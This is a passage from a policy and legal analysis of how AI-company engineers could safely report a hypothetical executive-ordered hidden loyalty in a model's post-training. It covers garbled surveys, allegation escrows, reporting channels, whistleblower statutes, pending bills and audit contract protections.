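When investigators cannot hide who answered a question, they can make the recorded answer ambiguous. The idea draws on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), a theory of how to use reports that nobody can verify. In the theory, a principal wants to stop misconduct, an agent may commit it, and a monitor sees what the agent does. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in.

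If the principal intervenes always and only when the monitor reports something, each intervention proves that the monitor talked. The agent can then threaten to retaliate only if the monitor reports, which keeps the monitor silent. A principal who responds too readily to reports therefore stops receiving them. The paper concludes that successful policies must garble the monitor's information, so that the principal's actions don't reliably reveal what the monitor said.

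An AI company's board could help keep engineers who report problems anonymous by also auditing some post-training work at random. Suppose that engineers on 5% of teams report a problem, and that the board audits all those teams and a random 20% of the others. Only about 21% of the audited teams would then include someone who had reported a problem, so a chief executive who learned of an audit could not conclude much about whether anyone on that team had done so.

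In a garbled survey, engineers answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Has anyone asked you to keep work from the board?" The software records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to "yes" with probability p. An engineer whose recorded answer is "yes" can then truthfully point out that the software records some "no" answers as "yes".

The investigators can still estimate how many people really said yes. If the true rate is t, the recorded rate y consists of the people who said yes and the share p of everyone else:

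y = t + (1 − t) × p

Rearranging this gives:

t = (y − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and a recorded rate of 0.4, the estimated true rate is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.25. But the estimate is very uncertain in a small group. With 20 people, the standard error is about 0.14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about one half.

More garbling protects people better and makes the estimate worse. The table assumes that 20 people answer and that the true rate is 25%.

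| Chance of changing a "no" to "yes" | Expected recorded rate | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 40% | About 63% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | About 63% | 40% | 0.22 |

The protection is weaker than it sounds. At p = 0.2, somebody who obtained the recorded answers would have a 63% chance of being right about any engineer marked "yes". Most engineers on a post-training team could work this out, and some would answer "no" because of it. The protection is stronger when fewer people would truthfully say yes. If only 5% would, about 21% of recorded "yes" answers are real.

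A garbled survey cannot detect a low true rate in a small team. If one of the 12 engineers has something to report, the software would record 3.2 "yes" answers on average. If nobody has, it would record 2.4, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 1.4 in either direction. The committee would also not learn from the survey whom to interview.

A garbled survey would work better in a research division of 400 people, where the standard error in the earlier example falls to about 0.03. The committee could learn, without obtaining any names, whether managers often ask staff to hide work from the board.

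### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested whether garbling makes people more willing to report. They worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, whose senior managers wanted to hear more from workers. Interviewers from a local university's research institute phoned 2,245 workers at two plants, outside working hours, and asked each whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

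The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to garbled ones, in which the system changed a "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2. The interviewer explained that a "yes" would always be recorded as "yes" but a "no" would sometimes be changed, so anyone who said yes would not be the only one. The researchers also varied whether interviewers first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, and whether they asked which team or supervisor the worker had.

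| Type of harassment | Reporting under direct questions, with no other measures | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

These effects are large even after subtracting the "yes" answers that the software added. Neither building rapport nor leaving out team details significantly increased reporting. A committee that relies on friendly interviewers to reassure engineers may therefore not hear more from them, though rapport may help more in a long interview than in a phone survey.

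Garbling raised reporting even after allowing for workers who might have said yes out of confusion. About 9% of the workers in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of them as having said no, the increase was still 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The interviewers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups answered alike, which suggests that the garbling itself raised reporting, not a general impression that the survey was safe.

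The analysis assumes that nobody falsely accused a supervisor. If garbling also made false accusations feel safer, some of the additional reports would be false. The experiment cannot rule this out, because nobody knew independently which workers' supervisors had harassed them.

The engineers also differ from the garment workers in that most of the 12 would be witnesses, whereas the workers described what somebody had done to them. Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses run the same risk of retaliation as victims and may gain less from reporting. Garbling also works only if people trust whoever runs the survey. The interviewers in Bangladesh heard each worker's real answer before entering a code for it. One interviewer failed to follow the procedure, so the researchers discarded that interviewer's 101 surveys. In the hypothetical, the engineers would have to believe that the survey software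 worked as the committee said, even though the chief executive's staff might maintain the systems it ran on.

The researchers could fix the number of changed answers in advance, and they aimed for two in every ten. Fixing the number makes the estimate more precise. In the example with 20 people, the error from garbling alone would fall from about 0.10 to 0.05. But it protects people less if the data leak, because anyone who knows how many answers the software changed can work out how many of the "yes" answers are real. A committee should probably let the number vary and accept the extra error.

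### Allegation escrows

An allegation escrow is meant to give the committee several witnesses at once, whereas a garbled survey can only suggest that something is wrong. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that a trusted intermediary hold each person's report and forward it only when a set number of others have made matching reports, so that nobody has to accuse a powerful person alone.

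The reports may also be stronger evidence. People who use an escrow do not know whether anyone has reported before them, so they cannot copy an earlier accusation. Two matching reports are therefore more likely to be independent, unless the engineers have already discussed the matter with each other.

The main weakness of the escrow is that a matching report may never arrive. Suppose each person who knows about the change has a 20% chance of using the escrow, whatever the others do. If six people know, an engineer who deposits a report has a 67% chance that at least one of the other five does too. If only two know, the chance is 20%.

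Matches have been fairly rare in practice. Callisto, which runs an escrow for reports of sexual assault at American universities, matched 10% of the records in its system between 2015 and 2018, and 15% in the 2017–18 school year. A later two-year pilot also matched 15%. In the garment factories, only 8% to 17% of teams with at least one worker willing to report a given kind of harassment had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that escrows are unlikely to help when victims are this isolated.

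An escrow might work better for a secret change to training, because several people usually work on the same change. But they may not recognise that they saw the same thing. One engineer might report odd conversations about boardrooms, and another a cancelled test, without either of them naming the chief executive. An escrow that matched reports only by the name of the accused would miss the connection. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a design, developed at Harvard with Psst, that would match reports by company and subject instead. That should catch more related reports, but it should also match more unrelated ones.

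Waiting for a match in escrow is also risky because the company could delete the logs that would confirm the report. Ayres and Unkovic would let people withdraw from the escrow and complain directly at any time. An engineer who knows that the logs last 30 days should do this well before they are deleted if there is still no match.

The accused can attack an escrow too. A chief executive could get an ally to file a false report to see whether it triggers a match. To deter this, *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes tying each report to a verified identity. When reports match, the system reveals the identities of everyone who filed them to the authorities. The paper also proposes splitting the encrypted information among several independent organisations, so that the accused would have to compromise at least half of them to learn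 anything.

Their design also deals with clues from timing. The organisations file dummy reports at random moments so a real one does not stand out. Staff register when they join the company, because an engineer who registered the day after arguing with the chief executive would be easy to guess.

Each person can choose how many matching reports there must be before the system releases theirs. If three people set thresholds of two, three and five, the system releases nothing. If a fourth person then sets a threshold of three, it releases three of the reports and holds the one that requires five. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing their employer might want a threshold of 50 or more. That could make sense for a complaint about pay across a large company, but with 12 engineers the system would never release any reports.

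Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses a related arrangement, in which people sign a statement and their names become public only if enough others sign. The paper assumes that retaliation against each person weakens as the group grows, and that some people are already committed to signing. Under those assumptions, the arrangement helps if the threshold is high enough to protect those who sign and low enough to reach. Signatories may recant under pressure, so if four names are needed for safety and one person might back out, the organiser should wait for five. That would be difficult if only six people know what happened. The organiser might also be collecting names to leak them.

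Theorists disagree about how much good escrows do. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) shows that, in its model, a rule that makes reports public only if both of two witnesses accuse the same person can never produce both highly informative reports and a low rate of offending. This is a reason not to assume that requiring a match will deter a chief executive, though it does not show that escrows are useless.

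Even a successful escrow only delays somebody learning the engineers' names. TIME points out that insiders who come forward together through Psst can still face retaliation.

### Reporting channels for AI staff

Engineers at AI companies have a few outside reporting channels that did not exist in 2023. The one with legal power behind it is the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, run by the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to such a company can submit a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language. The AI Office can then ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are, which is usually difficult with anonymous reports.

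The European Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). According to eucrim, a European law journal, the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report back on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Until 2 August 2026, confidentiality was the main protection for people reporting breaches of the Act, because EU law against retaliation did not automatically cover them.

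A hidden loyalty might well fall within the tool's scope. A guide by AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, quotes the AI Office as welcoming information about activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as breaches of the Act. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous needs to choose the right form, however, because the European Commission's similar-sounding *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

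There is little evidence of how many people use the Commission's AI whistleblower tool. AI CERTs, a trade site, reported that the Commission had published no figures by early 2026. It also reported that the equivalent tool for the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, received 20 submissions in 2024. If the AI tool gets similar numbers, any one company might be the subject of a handful of reports a year.

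An engineer unsure whether anything is wrong could start with Third Opinion, which AIWI launched in December 2024 under its earlier name, OAISIS. OAISIS (2024) describes a service that lets people working in AI submit questions without revealing confidential information. The organisation vets the questions and arranges anonymous exchanges with independent experts. One of the 12 might ask whether labs normally write special training examples about their own executives. The service would suit engineers on a compartmentalised project, but a detailed question can identify an engineer just as a detailed finding can. The experts can also only give advice.

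Psst's encrypted "safe" is the closest thing AI staff have to an allegation escrow. Insiders can ask its lawyers to do nothing with their information unless someone else raises similar concerns. Psst introduces the two only if both agree, so an engineer can still say no after a match, which an automatic escrow would not allow. According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), as of August 2025 Psst's own staff did the matching while it developed software to take over. Engineers therefore had to trust Psst's employees with what they wrote.

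Neither AIWI nor Psst appears to have published how many AI engineers have used these services, or how often Psst has found a match. The Callisto figures are a rough guide at best. AI companies employ far fewer people than universities have students, but one secret project could give several employees the same concern.

### How anonymity weakens the evidence

A chief executive whom the committee accuses will want to answer the evidence, and may need details to do so. Even an innocent one cannot rebut "you told someone to change the model", but they might be able to rebut "you told an engineer on 3 March, after the product meeting" by proving that they were on a plane that day. But a guilty executive could use the same details to identify the engineer.

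Universities face the same problem with harassment complaints. Ayres and Unkovic cite US government guidance that the rights of the accused may force a school to either break a promise of confidentiality or drop the investigation. A company's board has more freedom than a public university, but a chief executive who loses their job could sue, and a court might order the committee to name its witnesses.

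Escrows can make this unfairness worse. The accuser's report records what they remembered at the time, while the accused may first hear of it years later. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear an accusation deposit their own account in advance. A chief executive would do this by writing down the reason for a change to the model when ordering it, which a well-run company should require anyway.

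Unnamed testimony also deserves less weight. The committee may be unable to check whether an anonymous writer worked on the team or had just been refused a promotion. If the report is twice as likely when the allegation is true as when it is false, instead of four times as in the earlier example, it raises the probability of the allegation from 5% to about 10%, not 17%. A second anonymous report might add nothing, because the same person could have written both. Arun and colleagues propose systems that verify insiders without revealing their names, which would solve part of this problem.

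For most of the 12 engineers, a confidential interview is therefore better than an anonymous report. The investigators can ask how the engineer knows something, look for a record that confirms it, and then rely on the record in their findings. The only engineer who heard the order may have no such record. In that case, the committee must either leave the order out of its findings or ask the engineer to testify by name.

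## What protects an engineer who talks from retaliation?

Suppose the engineer who heard the chief executive's order agrees to testify by name, and three weeks later the company dismisses them in a reorganisation. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason or none, so the engineer needs a statute that forbids dismissal for testifying. Several statutes might apply, but each protects only certain reports, and an honest engineer can lose protection by telling the wrong person.

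None of these laws is likely to help an engineer unless it covers people in their position, what they want to report, and reports to their chosen recipient.

### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries from retaliation. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers employees of those companies' contractors. The engineer must reasonably believe that they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. They can report it to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor, or to someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate, which probably includes the special committee's lawyers.

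Section 806 did little for staff at AI start-ups while those companies were private. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so its engineers now meet the first requirement, which is to work for a listed company. If the company in the hypothetical were listed too, the engineer would still have to connect the hidden loyalty to fraud. That would be fairly easy if the company had told investors that its model treats everybody alike. If it had told them nothing on the subject, the engineer would have the harder task of arguing that the omission misled them. The audit committee of a listed company must also let staff complain confidentially and anonymously, but only about accounting and auditing.

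The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley by letting employees sue directly in federal court, whether or not the company is listed, and giving those who win twice their lost pay. However, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior management about suspected securities violations and then lost his job. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not cover him, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

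An engineer could avoid the first of these mistakes by sending the SEC a written report before the committee's interview. According to the Court, Dodd-Frank then also protects the engineer from retaliation for what they said internally about the same suspected violation.

### State law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers private companies and protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of any state or federal statute or any regulation. They can report to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law also forbids an employer to punish an employee because the employer believes the employee has reported something or may do so. That could help the three engineers in the earlier example who stayed silent, since the chief executive might dismiss them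 along with the one who talked.

Section 1102.5 requires the engineer to reasonably believe that the reported conduct violates a statute or regulation, and no statute plainly forbids training a model to favour its maker's chief executive. Using the company's main product for personal benefit would probably breach the chief executive's duty of loyalty to the company, but judges developed most of the law on that duty, so the breach may not meet that requirement. Selling the model as impartial might deceive customers, which consumer protection statutes forbid. Having a lawyer name the likely statute before the interview would help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong.

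California's legislature wrote SB 53 partly to protect people who warn of AI dangers that break no other law, but it would do little for the post-training team. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might include the two evaluators but probably not the three data staff. A safety warning also qualifies only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out.

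An engineer would have a better argument if the change broke SB 53. For example, the company might have published a safety framework that requires experts to review every change to training, and then falsely claimed to be following it. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This may be the law's most useful provision when the suspect is the chief executive.

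Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is broader. It covers employees, former employees and some independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Such a danger would be hard to show for a slanted chatbot, though easier if hospitals or police forces relied on the model. The state's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, puts new duties on frontier developers but has no retaliation rule, so an engineer who reported a breach would rely on section 740.

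### European law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects an unusually wide group, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and colleagues who help someone report. Engineers can report through the company's internal channel or directly to an authority, and in limited circumstances can go public. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

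A loyalty that an executive secretly ordered might well breach the AI Act, for instance if the company left it out of the technical documentation the Act requires. But the Directive works through each member state's employment law, so it would probably help an engineer in Dublin far more than one in San Francisco.

| Law | Does it cover the 12 engineers? | Would a report of the hidden loyalty qualify? | Who must receive it? |
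|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Yes, if the company or its parent is listed | Only as suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer with authority to investigate |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes | Only as a possible securities violation | The SEC, in writing, before any retaliation |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, in California | Only if they reasonably think it broke a statute or regulation | An agency, a supervisor, or an employee with authority to investigate |
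| SB 53 | Probably only two or three of them | Not as a danger, but perhaps as a breach of SB 53 itself | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a safety colleague with authority to investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, in New York | If they reasonably think it broke a law or endangered public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Mainly those who work in the EU | If they reasonably think it breached the AI Act | The internal channel, an authority or, in limited cases, the public |

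Engineers have the least protection when they work in the United States for a private company that has told investors and customers nothing about how its model treats the company's executives. They could report serious misconduct and still be unable to name a law it broke.

Criminal law may help an engineer who goes to the police or the FBI. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and another nonprofit. This provision would not cover a report to Congress.

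### Does answering an outside auditor's questions count?

None of the six laws in the table names an outside auditor as a recipient. An engineer who gives the same account to the committee's lawyer and to an outside auditor could therefore be protected only for what they told the lawyer.

Section 806 provides the best argument for protecting engineers who talk to the auditor, because an auditor whom the company pays to look for misconduct is arguably "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. The argument is weaker for an organisation such as Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, and for an auditor whose contract covers only tests of the model. Section 806 also protects employees who cause information to reach a federal agency, which might cover an engineer who knew the auditor would pass the account on to the SEC.

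State law is less likely to protect an engineer who talks to an outside auditor. California protects reports to "another employee" with authority to investigate, and an outside auditor is not an employee. New York requires the report to go to a supervisor or a public body. The EU Directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, so an auditor in that role could receive protected reports in Europe.

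Bills now in Congress have the same gap. It is most striking in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, because the draft would create a new class of auditors, licensed "independent verification organizations" that large developers would have to hire. The auditors could refer violations to the Attorney General, and if they learned of an imminent catastrophic risk from a developer's failure to comply, they would have to refer the matter within seven days. Yet the draft's section on retaliation protects people who inform regulators, Congress or their own managers, and does not mention the auditors. An engineer's account could therefore reach the Attorney General through an auditor without the engineer being clearly protected.

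Until that changes, an engineer should send the same account to a protected recipient before talking to an auditor. Their manager would usually count, but the engineer may not want to tell them. An independent director with authority to investigate is a better choice, as is the SEC if investors may have been misled.

### Proving that the report was the reason

Under section 806, an engineer who passes all three tests must then show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. California uses the same two steps.

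Suppose the company decides to cut two of the 12 engineers. Before the investigation, the engineer who heard the order ranked fourth from the bottom. After the interview, their manager lowers their score for teamwork, and they fall to second from the bottom and lose their job. If the manager lowered the score because of the interview, the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have cut this engineer anyway, and its earlier ranking is evidence against that.

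The Supreme Court strengthened the employee's position in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 806 does not require an employee to prove that a manager wanted to punish him, so long as his complaint played a part in the decision.

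Murray's complaint resembles the one in the hypothetical because in both cases someone senior wants to slant information that customers take to be impartial. But SEC rules required Murray to certify his independence, so he could point to a rule he would have broken by giving in to the pressure. No comparable rule exists for a post-training team.

California also presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. SB 497 introduced this presumption in 2024, and the employer can rebut it. An engineer interviewed on 1 June and dismissed on 15 August would have the presumption in their favour. The 90 days would end on 30 August, so a chief executive could avoid the presumption by waiting until September. The engineer could still sue, but would need other evidence that the interview was the reason for the dismissal.

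Confidentiality can make retaliation harder to prove, because an engineer must show that the company knew or suspected they had talked. The better the investigators protect the engineer's name, the harder this is to show if the chief executive guesses it. The committee's lawyers should therefore keep a dated, sealed record of who reported what, which an engineer could ask them to produce in a later lawsuit. The record would show that the engineer made a protected report, but they would still need evidence that the chief executive suspected them.

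### How often do claims succeed?

Employees rarely won early cases under section 806. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that, in the law's first three years, employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by the Labor Department's investigators and 6.5% of those decided by its judges on appeal. Many lost because officials read the law narrowly and rejected their claims without looking closely at why the company had fired them. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by the law's sponsors, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover such employees.

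These percentages leave out settlements and predate both the 2010 amendment and *Murray*, so an engineer's chances today are probably better. They would have to be much better for a claim to make up for the lost pay on average. An engineer who loses $1 million in pay and has a 20% chance of winning double back pay would recover an average of $400,000, before legal costs. Double back pay makes up for the loss on average only if the engineer has at least a 50% chance of winning, and the single back pay available under section 806 does so only if the engineer is certain to win.

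Claims can also take years. The Labor Department is supposed to investigate a section 806 complaint within 60 days, and an employee can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, the jury found for him in 2017, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time over the wording of a jury instruction, and Murray faced a second trial.

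### Two recent dismissals at AI companies

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Kim joined in 2024 and soon took a leadership position. The lawsuit claims that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored his directives. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded to requests for comment when Reuters published its report.

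Kim's complaint shows how hard it is to fit a safety concern into California law. It alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also mentions concerns about discriminatory bias. The discrimination example helps Kim because specific statutes forbid discrimination. A court may still ask whether warning that a company will break the law is the same as reporting that it has. Kim cannot rely on SB 53, which took effect more than three months after the dismissal.

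The second case involves a more senior employee. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, which seems a little too pessimistic for California. If her objections counted as protected reports, the 90-day presumption should apply to a dismissal within weeks of them. OpenAI would then have to support its explanation, and the outcome would depend on whether the discrimination happened and whether the company normally dismisses people for it. It may be harder to determine whether objecting to a risky but perhaps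 lawful product counts as a protected report.

### The bills in Congress

Senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, have proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. "Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act" (2025), a statement from Coons's office, says that AI companies' restrictive agreements discourage staff from going to the government. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them for reporting any violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay and legal costs,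 and no contract could waive these rights.

The bill would protect the engineer in the hypothetical better than section 806. It would apply even if the company were not publicly listed, and the suspected violation could involve any federal law, including the ban on deceiving consumers. Its protection for reporting dangers would also help if, say, a government agency relied on the altered model for security work.

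In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The same month, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, a much wider package that includes its own whistleblower section.

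The draft's protection looks narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as covering reports of violations of federal AI law, and its definition of an "AI violation" leaves out dangers. However, the text also protects any other disclosure covered by two paragraphs of the law on federal employees. That law protects reports of substantial dangers and of abuses of authority, and a secretly ordered loyalty fits "abuse of authority" rather well. It is uncertain whether a court would apply wording written for civil servants to a private company, and the summary gives no sign that the sponsors intended this.

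In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill omits the draft's whistleblower section, although it would create a confidential government channel for reporting AI incidents. Employees could use the channel, but the bill would not stop a company from firing them for doing so.

| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Status on 6 December 2026 |
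|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to serious dangers, and security lapses | Went to a Senate committee in May 2025; not law |
| Amendment to the defence bill | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026; the defence bill is not yet law |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal law on AI, and perhaps more | Discussion draft; its sponsors have introduced only part of it |
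| FRONTIER Act | None | Before the House since July 2026; not law |

The two House proposals could also weaken state protections. The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, say the draft would turn leading state whistleblower laws into national standards. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois bill go further than the draft, because they require companies to tell staff their rights and provide an anonymous internal channel. The draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including SB 53. Section 1102.5 should survive, since the draft spares laws of general application.

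Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance as written because it would override so much state law. For whistleblowers in California, whether the draft would do more harm than good depends on who they are. The three data staff, whom SB 53 probably does not cover, would gain from the federal protection and lose little. An evaluator who wanted to use the anonymous channel might lose it.

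### What AIWI would change

AIWI wants Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act after fixing several gaps, one of which affects auditors. Evaluators who test a model before release may discover that a company has reported its results selectively, but they work for an outside organisation and often have no paid contract with the company. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect these evaluators from retaliation by the company. They would extend it to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would also protect the auditor in the hypothetical if, for instance, the chief executive pressed the auditor's employer to remove them from the work.

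Many AI engineers in the United States hold H-1B or similar visas that depend on their employer's continued sponsorship. An engineer who loses such a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the bill, they would have to give the Labor Department 180 days before suing. They and their family might have to leave the country four months before a judge could hear the case.

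AIWI proposes that withdrawing an engineer's visa sponsorship because of a protected report should count as retaliation, and that the government should let the engineer stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This protection would begin when the engineer filed a credible complaint, before it was decided. It seems essential for a post-training team. If four of the 12 engineers held sponsored visas, fear of losing them could keep those four silent without any threat from the chief executive.

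Everyone else would also have to go without the job while the case went on. AIWI wants the bill to allow injunctions, court orders that could keep an engineer in the job once there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. California's Labor Commissioner can already ask a court for such an order. The bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that lets the Labor Department order provisional reinstatement after an investigation. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce those reinstatement orders, so an explicit power in the bill would be safer.

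The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken the engineer's protection in the case considered here. Gitau and colleagues warn that an engineer would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it, and that a company could cite any token response in its defence. In the hypothetical, the company could cite the special committee, and the engineer might lose protection because the board had already begun to investigate the reported danger.

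AIWI would also add California's 90-day presumption, protection for refusing an unlawful order, and explicit compensation for lost equity.

### Employers' objections

UBS argued in *Murray* that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions if employees did not have to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had deliberately made the test less protective of employers, and that an employer could still win by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. This only partly answers the concern for a small team, because a manager who dismissed a poor engineer for good reasons but kept no records might be unable to meet the higher standard of proof.

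Employers can also object that a presumption based on timing invites abuse. An engineer who expects a bad review could file a report and get 90 days of protection. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes invented reports, but not weak ones made for selfish reasons. However, the presumption is rebuttable, and a company that documented the poor work before the report should usually be able to rebut it.

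Another worry is that an engineer reporting a change to training might reveal trade secrets, such as the data or methods behind the company's main product. The federal proposals protect only lawful acts and, outside the company, only reports to the government, so they would not protect an engineer who posted the training data online. The worry would be more serious if the law also protected some public disclosures, as AIWI suggests, for example when official channels have failed.

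The strongest objection may be to AIWI's proposed fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for demoting one person. Supporters would reply that smaller fines do not deter companies of this size.

Whistleblower protection in general seems to face milder opposition than other AI rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that even innovation-minded commentators such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had reacted favourably to bills like SB 53.

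### What an audit contract could add

A company can promise its engineers more than the law requires, so an auditor could ask for several protections before starting work. The first is a promise not to retaliate against anyone for talking to the auditor, whether or not the conduct they discuss turns out to be illegal. The contract should let the engineers enforce this promise themselves. Otherwise only the auditor could sue, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year might choose not to.

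The contract could also state that the auditor has authority to investigate on the board's behalf, which would strengthen an engineer's claim under section 806. The contract cannot make the auditor an employee under California law, so it could also let engineers have a copy of their account sent immediately to a named independent director.

The company could agree that, for a year after the interviews, it will not dismiss or demote anyone on the team, cut their pay or withdraw their visa sponsorship without the independent directors' approval. The agreement should cover all 12 engineers, including those who said nothing, so that it does not reveal who talked. It would last four times as long as California's presumption. The directors could still approve dismissing someone whose work was poor.

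A promise not to retaliate is more credible if the company backs it with money. The company could place a year's pay for all 12 engineers with an independent agent, who would pay any engineer dismissed without the directors' approval and return the rest. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, including equity. At that rate, the deposit would be about $6.7 million. This is a lot to set aside for one audit, but the company would get all of it back if it kept its promise.

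The auditor's own staff need a similar term, because the law may not protect them from the company they are examining. The company could agree not to ask for the removal of an evaluator who raises a concern. It could also let the auditor publish how many interviewees left the company within a year. If five of the 12 had left, readers would want an explanation, even if the auditor named no one.

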